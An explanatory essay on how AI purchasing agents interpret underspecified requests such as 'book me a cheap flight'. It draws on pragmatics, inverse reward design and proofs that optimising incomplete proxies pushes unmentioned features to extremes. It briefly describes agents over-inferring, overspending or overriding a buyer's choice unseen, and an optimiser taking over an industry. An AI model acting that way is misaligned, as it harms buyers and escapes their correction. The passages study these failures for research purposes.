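# How AI agents should fill the gaps in short purchase and booking instructions

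## What a short purchase instruction leaves unsaid

An AI shopping agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that can search for products or bookings, choose among the offers and pay for one. People instruct these agents in ordinary language, mostly with short requests such as "book me a cheap flight to Boston on Friday" or "order more coffee". Many different purchases would fit either request, and the user would be happy with some, tolerate others and want a refund for the rest.

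The *buyer* is the person who gives the instruction and pays for the result. The *agent* is the AI system that searches, chooses and pays on the buyer's behalf. A person who does this job, such as a travel agent or broker, is a *human agent*. A *stated criterion* is anything the buyer put into words, such as "cheap" or "on Friday". An instruction is *underspecified* when several purchases would satisfy it as worded, but the buyer would not accept them all equally. Millions of stamps would satisfy "Buy me a first-class stamp", but the buyer doesn't mind which one arrives, so the instruction has no gap worth filling.

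*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Meta for what agents should be able to do, gives some reasons why people leave so much out: they may not realise that they need to be specific, they may not know what the agent can and cannot do, and natural language is ambiguous anyway. Leaving things out also saves effort. Recanati (2002), in *The limits of expressibility*, quotes the philosopher of language Jerrold Katz, who says that speakers rely on context mainly because it lets them be far more concise. A short instruction is therefore not a sign of carelessness, and an agent that insisted on a full specification would take away much of the convenience the buyer wanted from it.

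### Three kinds of gap

Take an invented case. A buyer in Chicago types "book me a cheap flight to Boston on Friday", and the agent finds four options.

| Option | Price | Connections | Travel time | Refundable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $129 | two | 14 hours | no |
| B | $189 | none | 2.5 hours | no |
| C | $176 | one | 5.5 hours | no |
| D | $412 | none | 2.5 hours | yes |

All four go to Boston on Friday, and A is the cheapest. B costs $60 more than A and takes 11.5 hours less.

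The buyer left out some *required details*, which any airline needs before it will take the order: the departure city, the date, and the passenger's name. These are hard to overlook because the agent can't complete the payment until it has filled in their fields on the booking form. Here the agent can fill in most of them immediately because it knows that the buyer is in Chicago.

An *unstated constraint* is a condition that the buyer did not mention but would still expect the purchase to meet. Many travellers would regard a fourteen-hour journey to a city two and a half hours away as a mistake, however much money it saved. Another common constraint is a limit on the total price, including bag fees, and for groceries the brand may be one too. Because no form has a field for these constraints, the agent can buy option A without getting an error message, and the buyer finds out from the confirmation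 email.

The buyer may also have *soft preferences*, things they would like but would give up for a lower price or better features elsewhere, such as an aisle seat, a departure after breakfast, or perhaps the refundable fare of option D. Economists describe such trades by giving each option a number, its *utility*, that measures how good it is for the buyer. Machine-learning papers call the same number *reward*.

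One can usually tell a constraint from a preference by imagining how the buyer would complain if it were not met. A discount would make up for an unmet preference, but a buyer whose constraint was violated would say "that's not what I asked for", even though the purchase matched the literal instruction. The same feature can be either. A connection is a nuisance to a student going home for the weekend but unacceptable to someone with a meeting at noon. The amount matters too, since a buyer who wouldn't mind C's five and a half hours may refuse A's fourteen. An agent therefore cannot rely on a fixed list that treats connections as a constraint and seats as a preference. It has to work out what counts as a constraint for this buyer on this trip.

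### Ambiguous wording and missing information

A gap can also arise in two ways, one easier for an agent to notice than the other. An instruction can be ambiguous, meaning that its words have several readings. "On Friday" could mean this Friday or the one after, and a buyer who wants to be in Boston on Friday might mean the arrival date. A careful reader can list these possibilities. An instruction can also omit a detail entirely. The buyer wrote nothing about connections, for example, so nothing in the sentence prompts an agent to consider them.

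("Cheap" is neither missing nor, strictly, ambiguous. It has one meaning with a blurred edge: A is surely cheap and D surely isn't, next to the others, while a price a little above B's might or might not be.)

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) draw the same line between ambiguity and missing information in *AM-Bench*, which tests agents on command-line and workflow tasks such as setting directory permissions. They wrote 48 tasks in full, then produced versions in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. A constraint counts as ambiguous if its scope is open to interpretation, and as missing if nobody has stated it. They ran five models in four harnesses (software that supplies a model with context and manages its use of tools).

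When instructions included all the necessary information, agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs and kept to the constraints in 98.7%. When the goal was missing, completion fell to 13.8%. When the constraints were missing, agents still completed the task in 77.5% of runs, but they kept to the constraints in only 4.7% and did both in none. Ambiguous constraints reduced compliance less, to 46.6% of runs, and agents both complied and completed the task in 33.7%.

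One would expect this pattern from the flight example, since an agent can't book without a destination but can book the wrong flight without knowing the buyer's limits. The numbers don't apply to shopping, though, because Huang and colleagues scored agents against restrictions that they had deleted from the instructions. These included rules about which protected data an agent may open, and an agent may have had little chance of guessing some of them. It is much easier to guess that most travellers dislike fourteen-hour journeys. But in shopping too, the fact that an agent completed a purchase is poor evidence that the purchase was a good one.

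### The servant, the dice game and the steak

In *Legal and political hermeneutics* (enlarged edition, Boston, 1839), a book on interpretation, the jurist Francis Lieber imagined a housekeeper who gives a servant some money and says "fetch some soupmeat". Lieber counted eight things the servant has to understand without being told. He should go now, or as soon as his other work allows. The money is for the meat and is not a present. He should buy the kind of meat this household commonly uses for soup, the best he can get at a fair price, from the family's usual butcher or some convenient stall. He should bring back the change, add nothing harmful to the meat, and remember that it is for the family's table and not his own.

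Lieber's list resembles a specification for a shopping agent. The servant knows the cut and the butcher from earlier errands, as an agent might know them from past orders. "A fair price" sets a limit without giving a figure. The change and the family's table concern the servant's *authority*, meaning what the buyer has expressly or implicitly permitted an agent to do. There is a good deal of law on authority.

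Lieber thought it would not have helped the housekeeper to say all eight things aloud, because each specification would have called for new ones. He recalled the nursery tales about a pedant who starves because he is so anxious to be clear that he can never finish asking for food. In *Regina v Brownlow* (1839), a real case from Lieber's day, an English court rejected a coroner's finding on a fireman killed by an exploding ship's boiler as defective. The finding described the water, the steam and the cinders at great length, but it failed to fix the times of the explosion and the death.

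One well-chosen word can make an instruction much clearer, so Lieber goes too far in concluding that speech is clearer the less we try to replace common sense with specification. If the buyer adds "nonstop" to the flight request, options A and C drop out, and the agent can use "cheap" to choose between B and D. But buyers often don't know which word to add until they see the offers.

An example in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) explains why. Someone tells him, "Shew the children a game." He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person objects that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order. The speaker plainly need not have, yet his complaint is fair, and nobody would accuse him of changing the instruction afterwards.

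Buyers very often leave a constraint unstated because they haven't thought of it. The buyer of the Boston flight may never have considered a fourteen-hour itinerary, because it hadn't occurred to them that anyone sold one. This limits what an agent can achieve by asking for all requirements in advance, because buyers may be unable to list a constraint that they would immediately recognise as breached.

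### Can a longer instruction close every gap?

The philosopher John Searle generalized from observations like these in *Literal meaning* (Searle, 2012, the online reprint of a 1978 paper), arguing that the literal meaning of a sentence applies only against a set of background assumptions. One of his examples is a diner who orders a hamburger. In a later version, which Recanati quotes, the diner orders a steak with fried potatoes and takes it for granted, without saying so, that the restaurant will not deliver the meal to his house, encase it in concrete or stuff it into his pockets. A waiter who brought the steak in concrete would not have carried out the order. He would not have missed a hint, irony or a figure of speech, because the diner meant his words literally.

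As Recanati presents the argument, several properties of background assumptions together make a complete list impossible. Their number is indefinite. They also depend on how the world happens to be. "Cut the grass" normally means using a mower, but where people slice grass into strips and sell it as instant lawn, it could mean using a blade. And nobody can write down one assumption without relying on other assumptions to interpret the new words.

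Each condition the buyer adds to the flight instruction rules out some bad itineraries but brings in new assumptions. If the buyer adds "no more than one connection", they assume that the stop leaves enough time to change planes, that it does not last until the next morning, and that the second flight leaves from the airport where the first one lands. If they add "with a reasonable layover", the agent has to interpret "reasonable", and a layover that is reasonable at noon may not be at two in the morning. If Searle is right, no finite list of conditions would close every gap.

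Some critics of Searle dispute what to call these assumptions. Itani (1996), in *What is the Literal Meaning of a Sentence?*, argues that Searle's examples concern sentences in use, and so what a speaker means by an utterance, while the sentence itself keeps the context-free meaning that Katz claimed for it. This dispute doesn't matter to a buyer, because the restaurant has to respect the ban on concrete whether it belongs to the meaning of the sentence or to the speaker's meaning.

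Wittgenstein raises a more practical objection in the *Philosophical Investigations*. He considers the worry that an explanation is never complete because someone can always ask for an explanation of its terms. He answers that an explanation needs to prevent only the misunderstandings that would occur without it, not every imaginable one. The instruction "Stand roughly here" is inexact but may work perfectly, and a signpost is adequate if it does its job under normal circumstances.

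This makes the task much smaller for purchases. Nobody needs to rule out a steak in concrete, because no restaurant serves one. A gap does harm only if a seller offers something that the buyer would reject and the agent might choose. For the Boston flight, that leaves the travel time, the connections, a price ceiling and perhaps the refund terms. The buyer needs only the conditions that an available offer could violate, though Searle may well be right that the full list never ends.

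The objection is weak, however, where it relies on the phrase "under normal circumstances", because which misunderstandings would occur depends on who receives the instruction. An experienced human travel agent would be very unlikely to sell the fourteen-hour itinerary without commenting on it. People have to test a given AI agent to find out whether it would comment, and until they do, neither the buyer nor the developer knows how much the instruction must spell out.

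### The coffee order

An agent that knows the buyer's habits may still not know what to buy. In a second invented case, the buyer types "order more coffee", and the account shows twelve past orders. Nine were for brand X, at $11 to $13. Two were for brand Y, both placed while brand X was out of stock. One was a box of capsules that the buyer gave as a present. Brand X now costs $24, and the agent can't tell from the past orders whether the buyer would still want it at that price.

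A shop can't process an order for "coffee" without a product and a quantity, and past orders are the natural place to look for both. Brand X seems the obvious choice, but its price has doubled, and the buyer has never paid more than $13 for it. The most the buyer would pay might be $15 or $30, and the twelve past orders don't show which, the same problem as with the housekeeper's "fair price". The buyer has twice accepted brand Y as a substitute, but only when brand X was unavailable, which is not quite the same as brand X being twice the price. The capsules also fit the instruction, but the buyer may not own a machine that takes them.

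An agent can draw on several kinds of evidence to fill gaps like these. It has the wording of the instruction, including what the buyer implied without saying, which philosophers call conversational implicature. It may also have the buyer's purchase history and know what other buyers generally want. It can consider the situation, such as the buyer's location, the date and today's prices. It can also ask the buyer a *clarifying question*, which is a question meant to fill a gap before the agent acts.

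## What goes wrong when an agent optimises only the stated criteria

An agent that follows a policy known as *literal optimisation* ignores the gaps in an instruction and buys the offer that scores best on the stated criteria. Given "book me a cheap flight to Boston on Friday", it buys the cheapest Friday flight to Boston, which is option A, at $129, with two connections and fourteen hours of travel.

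### The break-even calculation

Option A costs $60 less than option B but takes 11.5 hours longer, so it saves the buyer about $5.22 for each extra hour. It is the better choice only for a buyer who values an hour of their time at less than that.

Even the break-even of $5.22 an hour overstates the case for A, because it ignores the inconvenience of the two connections. If the buyer would pay $20 to avoid each one, they use up $40 of the $60 saving, and the break-even falls to $1.74 an hour. At $30 a connection, they cancel the whole saving even before the extra hours are counted. Option C, the compromise with one connection, is not the best of the four at any fixed value of time, because A beats it below $5.22 an hour and B beats it above that.

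Any agent that picks one of these flights is acting on some assumption about what an hour of travel time is worth. An agent that minimises only price effectively assumes zero, because it ranks the flights exactly as it would if the buyer had said an hour was worth nothing, even though the buyer never said this.

The buyer wrote "cheap", and B at $189 is arguably cheap too. The agent has treated a loose description as an order to find the lowest price, which isn't a very literal reading of the instruction.

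### Why the unmentioned features go to extremes

Suppose the agent searches a few more websites and finds a fifth option, E, which costs $127, takes 31 hours and includes a night on an airport floor. A price-minimising agent will switch from A to E, adding 17 hours of travel to save $2. It would make the same switch to save one cent, because its objective ignores travel time.

In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on Edge.org, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, will often set the others to extreme values. He added that the result may be highly undesirable if anyone cares about one of those others. He compared this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." For the flight, *n* is at least four (price,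 travel time, connections, refund terms) and *k* is one.

So a more thorough search can lead to a worse purchase. An agent that checked one website would have bought A, while one that checked more buys E. This happens only when the lower price comes with a drawback. If the more thorough agent had found the same seat on A for $119, the buyer would have been $10 better off.

Russell qualified his claim with "often", and *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, examines when the claim holds. It is likely to be true when the system pushes a variable to an unusually high or low value, but this is less obvious when the variable only has to reach an ordinary one. For example, a factory system that must make as many widgets as possible gains from taking over the whole industry, whereas one that must make fifteen could do so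 without taking over anything.

The same change can help a purchase instruction. If the instruction is "under $200" instead of "as cheap as possible", A, B and C all pass, and the agent no longer has a reason to prefer A. But it still has no reason to avoid A, because the price limit gives no basis for choosing among the three.

Even ordinary targets can cause trouble when events are uncertain. Suppose a system is penalised by the squared distance between its output and fifteen. Its expected penalty is then the variance of the output plus the squared distance between the average output and fifteen. Once the average is fifteen, the system can improve its score only by reducing the variance, and it may take extreme measures to do so. For example, an agent told to keep exactly two bags of coffee in the cupboard might pay for overnight delivery every time, or place a spare order with a second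 shop in case the first one is late.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalised this pattern as a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has *L* attributes, and the human's utility is a continuous function that rises with each one. A second function, which also rises with each attribute, measures the resources that a state of the world uses. Resource use is capped, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

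The human gives a robot a *proxy*, a stand-in objective that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes (*J* < *L*). The robot then continues indefinitely to change the world step by step to increase the proxy.

If this process settles at some state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out must be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

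This may do no harm if the floors are tolerable. The main theorem identifies when it does harm. For any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy will eventually bring the human down to that level or below if the floor of one unmentioned attribute is low enough. This is true for every incomplete proxy if, and only if, for each utility level, the feasible states that give the human at least that much utility form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are enough to ensure this, given some technical conditions. As an attribute grows, the utility added by a further unit, relative to the resources it takes, must keep shrinking towards zero.

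Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, so the best the designer can get is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement, maximising it gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while total utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

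### What the theorem leaves open for a short list

Buying a flight differs from this model. The robot in the theorem optimises without end, and the human's losses can grow without limit if the floor is low enough. A shopping agent chooses once, from a list of options that sellers thought worth offering, so the loss from even the worst Friday itinerary from Chicago to Boston is limited.

The proof also assumes that the robot can always reduce one attribute slightly to increase another. An agent booking a flight can't do this, because it has to choose from a fixed list. One flight could be both the cheapest and the fastest, and an agent that minimises only price would then buy the right one. The proof's shared resource limit does have a rough counterpart in shops, because comfort, speed and quality usually cost the seller money, and leaving them out is one way to reach the lowest price. But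 this is only a tendency, as the same product is sometimes sold at different prices.

The model fits the four flights better in another respect. In the recommendation example, utility rises at first as the system optimises the proxy and only later falls, and the same happens with the flights as the price drops. The table lists them from highest price to lowest and adds the cost of the buyer's time to each fare, for one buyer who values an hour at $3 and another who values it at $20. It ignores connections and refunds.

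| Option | Fare | Hours | Total cost at $3 an hour | Total cost at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | $412 | 2.5 | $419.50 | $462 |
| B | $189 | 2.5 | $196.50 | $239 |
| C | $176 | 5.5 | $192.50 | $286 |
| A | $129 | 14 | $171.00 | $409 |

The $20 buyer gains a lot by moving from D to B, then loses with each step after that. Even the fourteen-hour flight is better for this buyer than D, so an agent that minimises price can still do better than one that ignores it. The $3 buyer gains with every step down the list, so optimising price alone gives the right answer.

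### Tests of agents told to find the cheapest offer

This arithmetic shows what a price-minimising agent would do. Tests of shopping agents do not necessarily show whether current agents behave like one. *WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) gave agents tasks in four simulated electronics shops, such as finding the cheapest new white Xbox with at least 512 GB of storage. Experts had decided in advance which offers were correct, and an agent completed a task only if it returned all of those offers and no others.

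In WebMall's cheapest-offer tasks, the best agent, which ran on a GPT-5.4 model from March 2026, completed 63%. It failed the rest because it didn't return the right offers at the lowest price. WebMall therefore tests how well an agent optimises a stated criterion, the same skill that leads an agent to book the fourteen-hour flight. It doesn't measure whether the buyer would want to send the cheapest offer back.

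*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) comes closer to the problem, but it uses simulated phone tasks rather than purchases. In one example, a user asks an assistant to delete old documents to free up space. Deleting the largest old files would free the most space, but those files may include work that has no backup. The best of 16 models met every requirement in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. That figure is weak evidence of how often agents fail in daily use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed.

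Neither test shows how often agents told to find the cheapest or fastest option buy something their buyers would reject. The case against literal optimisation in shopping therefore depends more on the reasoning above than on these results.

### Holding the other features steady

An agent could avoid harm from unmentioned attributes by leaving them unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in their model, when the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, a suitable proxy and the human's utility rise together. They add that this is hard in practice, since the robot has to avoid affecting many attributes that it may not know about.

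A purchase poses a further difficulty because it has no starting state to preserve. The agent would have to choose a reference point, such as the buyer's last flight or a typical one on the route. If it chooses a 2.5-hour nonstop and looks for the lowest fare among similar flights, it buys B. This is close to what people usually mean by "a cheap flight", which is a normal flight at a low price.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting the human revise the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees improvement if, among other conditions, the proxy always includes the attributes that matter most at that moment and the robot moves slowly compared with the human's corrections. A buyer who sees A and replies "nonstop, please" is making such a correction, but it has to come before the agent buys a nonrefundable ticket.

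Other proposals would have the agent optimise less hard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper with several others on limiting optimisation power to reduce the risk from badly specified objectives. This approach is crude when the list is short. An agent that picked at random from the two cheapest flights would buy A half the time and C the other half, and both are worse than B for the $20 buyer.

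### Inverse reward design

A more precise remedy starts from why the buyer left out travel time. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that meets a situation its designer had not imagined when she wrote its reward function. They argue that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what she wants, but only for the kind of situation she had in mind.

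"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target. The designer expects dirt paths and grass, so she rewards speed and penalises grass. She never considers lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it. A robot that takes the function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way. But a designer who hated lava would have written the same function if she expected none on the map, because a lava penalty would make no difference there. So the robot should treat the written reward as no evidence about lava either way.

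The calculation runs backwards from the proxy to the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a given proxy if it leads to good behaviour, by her true goal, in the situations she has in mind:

P(proxy | true goal) ∝ exp(β × true utility of the behaviour the proxy produces in those situations)

The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. The robot starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives each possible goal before seeing the proxy. It multiplies each of these by the probability that a designer with that goal would have written this proxy, then rescales the results to sum to one to get the *posterior*, its probabilities after seeing the proxy.

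The robot then has to choose a route while still uncertain about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising average reward would not be enough, because it amounts to planning with the average goal and ignoring the uncertainty. Their robot instead draws a set of possible goals from the posterior and picks the route whose worst result across those goals is best. It also needs a baseline to compare each route with, and the one that worked best in their trials was the terrain the robot would normally have crossed in the designer's original setting.

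"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method on small grid maps. The robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. In a harder version, it had no lava indicator, only 50 numerical readings for each square. It did about as well if the designer defined the reward directly on those readings. Every method did much worse if she defined it on the output of a classifier that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

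### Applying it to the fourteen-hour flight

Fourteen-hour itineraries correspond to the lava in this example. Suppose the agent thinks the buyer is equally likely to value an hour at $3 or $20, and could have typed either "the cheapest flight" or "the cheapest nonstop". Suppose also that the buyer was picturing ordinary nonstop flights. Both phrases then lead to B, whatever an hour is worth. Whether buyers value an hour at $3 or $20, they are equally likely to use either phrase, so the agent learns nothing about the value of time from the word "cheapest", and the probabilities stay at 50% each.

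A is worth $25.50 more than B to the $3 buyer but $170 less to the $20 buyer. B is the better choice both on average and in the worst case.

Suppose instead that the buyer knows about long two-stop itineraries and had them in mind when typing "the cheapest flight". A $20 buyer who knew that would almost certainly have added "nonstop" to avoid A. With β set at an illustrative 0.02 per dollar, the $3 buyer leaves the word out about 62% of the time and the $20 buyer about 3% of the time. The agent's probability that it is dealing with the $3 buyer therefore rises from 50% to about 95%, and A becomes the better choice even though the instruction and the available flights are the same.

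Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to how people interpret language, where a listener asks why the speaker chose these words over others. However, they assume the robot knows the designer's original setting. A shopping agent has to guess what the buyer was picturing, and in this example what it buys depends on that guess.

Their rule for acting under uncertainty causes a second problem. Suppose the agent is 95% sure it is buying for the $3 buyer. Buying B then has a 95% chance of losing $25.50, an expected loss of about $24. Buying A has a 5% chance of losing $170, an expected loss of $8.50, so A is the better purchase. An agent that plans for the worst case will still buy B as long as it considers the $20 buyer possible.

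Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this kind of over-caution. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would avoid lava but also walk past a giant pot of gold, and they expect that asking the designer questions will be an important part of the solution. Their method has other limits that matter for shopping. Its reward functions are simple weighted sums, and it models the designer's mistakes as random, whereas buyers may repeatedly leave out the same things. It also needs a prior, as the follow-up paper *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes clear, and a poor initial guess about what buyers want can carry through to the result.

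### When the agent infers too much

An agent that has learned not to take "cheap" literally can make the opposite mistake. Suppose the buyer is a student with a free Friday, a long book and $150 in the bank. Flight A is the right choice because the student can't afford B, which costs $189. If the agent books B anyway because most people dislike connections, it overspends the student's budget to avoid a connection the student wouldn't mind.

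Mistakes can also add up. Suppose the agent infers that the buyer wants a nonstop flight and a refundable fare. Each guess sounds reasonable, but together they leave only D, which at $412 is more than three times the price of A. On average, D costs less than B only if the chance of cancelling is above 54%, so it makes sense only for someone who thinks they will probably cancel. The buyer asked for something cheap and got the most expensive flight on the list, which is as extreme a result as the fourteen-hour journey.

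These errors are harder to notice than literal ones. A buyer who gets A by mistake sees the fourteen hours in the confirmation email and complains. A buyer who wanted A and gets B sees a normal flight at a normal price and may never learn that A was for sale. A developer who adjusts an agent in response to complaints would hear much more about the first mistake and could easily end up with an agent that overspends.

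However, wrongly buying A costs the $20 buyer $170 in the example, while wrongly buying B costs the $3 buyer only $25.50. On those figures alone, the agent should buy A only if it is at least 87% sure that the buyer's time is worth so little. That supports B as the default for a bare request for a "cheap flight". The agent should still follow an instruction such as "cheapest, I don't care how long it takes", because that buyer has said how to weigh price against time. The 87% threshold would also be much too high for the student, who doesn't have the extra $60.

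Developers also give their models written guidance on how to read requests. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, describes the values and behaviour the company intends for them. Anthropic wants Claude's help to reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions" rather than "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". That is a reason not to buy A merely because it has the lowest price. But Anthropic also wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, and an agent that switched the student to B without telling them would fail that standard.

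Anthropic generally prefers judgment to fixed rules because rules often fail to anticipate a situation and can lead to poor results when followed rigidly. It sees a stronger case for rules when mistakes would be so serious that predictability becomes critical. By that reasoning, a firm spending limit could be a rule, while the number of connections a traveller will accept is a matter for judgment. Anthropic also warns that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as its constitution describes, so a buyer can't tell from the constitution alone which flight a Claude-based agent will book.

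## Inferring constraints from the wording of the request

The buyer's words are the first information an agent has, before it looks up past orders or asks questions. People infer a lot from how others phrase things, and *Logic and Conversation*, by the philosopher Paul Grice (1975), gives the classic account of how they do it. Speakers usually cooperate by saying roughly what the exchange needs at that point, and listeners count on them to do so. Grice named this the *cooperative principle*.

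Grice grouped the more specific rules, his *maxims*, into four categories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paul Grice*. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Under Quality, they should try to say what is true. Under Relation, they should be relevant, and under Manner, they should be clear. A listener who assumes the speaker is following these rules can infer things the speaker never said, which are called conversational implicatures.

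Suppose a buyer types "book me a flight to Boston on Friday, I have a meeting there at noon" without giving an arrival time. The buyer presumably mentioned the meeting because it affects the booking, so the agent can infer that the flight has to land well before noon. The agent can interpret "on Friday" using the maxim of manner, which is that speakers should be clear. A buyer who meant the Friday after this one would have needed to add something to be clear, so the coming Friday is the better reading.

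The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is "Could you close the door?", which has the form of a question but is a request. Shopping agents should be careful with this pattern, because "Can you get me to Boston for under $150?" may be a request to book a flight or a question about whether one exists at that price. A buyer who only wanted to know would be unhappy if the agent bought a ticket.

### "Cheap" and "cheapest"

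Someone who says "I ate some of the biscuits" usually conveys that they didn't eat all of them, because they could have said "all", which would have told the listener more. Linguists call this a *scalar implicature*. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a case where a weaker word on a scale leads the listener to infer that a stronger one does not hold.

"Cheap" and "cheapest" work in a similar way. A buyer who wanted the lowest fare, however uncomfortable the flight, could have typed "cheapest", which is only three letters longer. Typing "cheap" instead suggests that a low price is enough and that other things matter too. This is a reason to prefer option B, the $189 nonstop, to option A, the $129 flight that takes fourteen hours.

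The two words don't form a perfect scale, though, because the cheapest option isn't always cheap. On a holiday weekend, the cheapest flight to Boston might cost $600. "Cheap" implies a rough price ceiling that "cheapest" does not. A buyer who asked for the cheapest flight has arguably agreed to the $600, whereas one who asked for a cheap flight may prefer not to travel.

Implicatures are also weaker than stated criteria because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, a speaker can cancel them. A buyer can say "Book me a cheap flight, in fact the cheapest you can find" without contradiction. From "cheap" alone, an agent could reasonably infer that the buyer doesn't insist on the lowest fare, but it would be wrong. The mistake matters little if the buyer adds the second half before the agent pays.

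### Naming an airline

An agent can book a flight to Boston without the buyer naming an airline. A buyer who writes "book me a JetBlue flight to Boston" has given more information than the booking required, and under the maxim of Quantity, presumably did so because the airline matters to them. How much it matters is less clear, though this wording reads like a constraint, while "JetBlue if possible" would read like a soft preference.

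Naming an airline is weaker evidence that the buyer prefers it if the buyer is looking at a list of offers and says "the JetBlue flight". The buyer may want that flight for its departure time and mention the airline only to identify it.

### The Rational Speech Acts model

Michael Frank, Noah Goodman and others turned Grice's idea into a calculation, the *Rational Speech Acts* model. According to *Categorical Tools for Natural Language Processing* (2022), the model treats speaker and listener as rational agents who try to choose words that are informative in context. The listener estimates how likely the speaker would have been to choose these words for each thing they might have wanted.

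Suppose the only options are flights A and B, and the buyer is equally likely to want either one and can say either "cheap" or "cheapest". The calculation has three steps.

1. Imagine a listener who takes words at face value. On hearing "cheapest", this listener picks A. On hearing "cheap", which fits both flights, the listener picks either with probability 0.5.
2. Imagine a speaker who chooses each word in proportion to its chance of getting that listener to pick the right flight. A speaker who wants A says "cheapest" two times in three and "cheap" one time in three. A speaker who wants B always says "cheap", because "cheapest" would never work.
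3. The agent hears "cheap" and reasons backwards. The word has probability 1/3 if the buyer wants A and 1 if the buyer wants B, so B has a posterior probability of 75%.

The answer depends heavily on which words the speaker could have used. If the speaker could also have said "nonstop", which fits only B, a speaker who wants B says "nonstop" two times in three and "cheap" one time in three. "Cheap" is then equally likely from both speakers, and the posterior for B drops back to 50%. To apply this reasoning to a real instruction, an agent has to guess which other words the buyer considered.

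The evidence that people reason this way is mixed. *Categorical Tools for Natural Language Processing* cites experiments on children and adults that support the model, but also the criticism that it assumes speakers are too rational. *Comparing Models of Associative Meaning* (2018) studied games in which players relied on associations between words, because no clue was strictly true or false of its target. Models without the back-and-forth reasoning best described both speakers and listeners in these games. "Cheap" has a fairly definite meaning, so it is closer to the cases where the theory does well, but buyers also use vaguer words, such as when they ask for a "nice" hotel or a "fun" present.

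### Pointing at a flight and describing a preference

In the example above, the agent only had to identify one flight. An agent that will book for the same buyer again also needs to know why they wanted it. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, extended the Rational Speech Acts approach to do this. Their agent uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the buyer's preferences:

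P(preferences | words, flights) ∝ P(words | preferences, flights) × P(preferences)

The first factor on the right is a model of the speaker. Lin and colleagues assume that people choose their words for two purposes, to get the right flight now and to tell the agent what they like in general. They write the speaker as a weighted mixture:

P(words | preferences, flights) = α × P_action(words | preferences, flights) + (1 − α) × P_reward(words | preferences)

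P_action is the probability that the buyer would use these words to pick out a flight. To compute it, the model takes each available flight, multiplies the chance that a buyer with these preferences wants it by the chance that these words refer to it, and adds up the results. P_reward is the probability that the buyer would use these words to describe their preferences, whatever flights are on offer. The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how "nearsighted" the buyer is, meaning how much they care about this booking compared with later ones.

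Suppose a buyer choosing among three flights says "the JetBlue flight", which is also the most expensive. Beforehand, the agent considers it equally likely that the buyer likes JetBlue or that the buyer likes expensive flights, perhaps because they associate a high fare with comfort. Either buyer would want this flight and could equally well call it "the JetBlue flight" or "the expensive flight", so P_action is 0.5 for both. But "the JetBlue flight" describes a preference for JetBlue much better than a preference for expensive flights, so say P_reward is 0.8 for the first preference and 0.1 for the second.

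| Evidence the agent uses | Probability of the words if the buyer likes JetBlue | Probability if the buyer likes expensive flights | Posterior for liking JetBlue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen flight only (α = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Description only (α = 0) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.68 |

The agent learns nothing from the choice of flight alone, because both buyers would have made it. If the agent treats the words only as a description, it becomes 89% confident, which is too high if the buyer was only using them to point to a flight. With α at 0.5, its confidence is 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.30), or 68%.

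A second booking can show whether the buyer prefers JetBlue or expensive flights. Suppose JetBlue is now the cheapest of three and the buyer again says "the JetBlue flight". A buyer who liked expensive flights would not want this one, so their P_action falls to zero and the probability that they would say these words falls to 0.05. For a buyer who prefers JetBlue, that probability is still 0.65. The posterior probability that the buyer prefers JetBlue therefore rises from 68% to about 97%.

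Lin and colleagues point out that a buyer who chose an expensive JetBlue flight may still prefer cheaper flights when all else is equal.

### The FlightPref experiment

Lin and colleagues collected their data with FlightPref, a game played by pairs of online workers. One worker played a customer and received made-up preferences as weights on eight features: price, number of stops, length of the longest stop, time between arrival and a meeting, and each of four airlines. The other played an assistant who couldn't see the weights.

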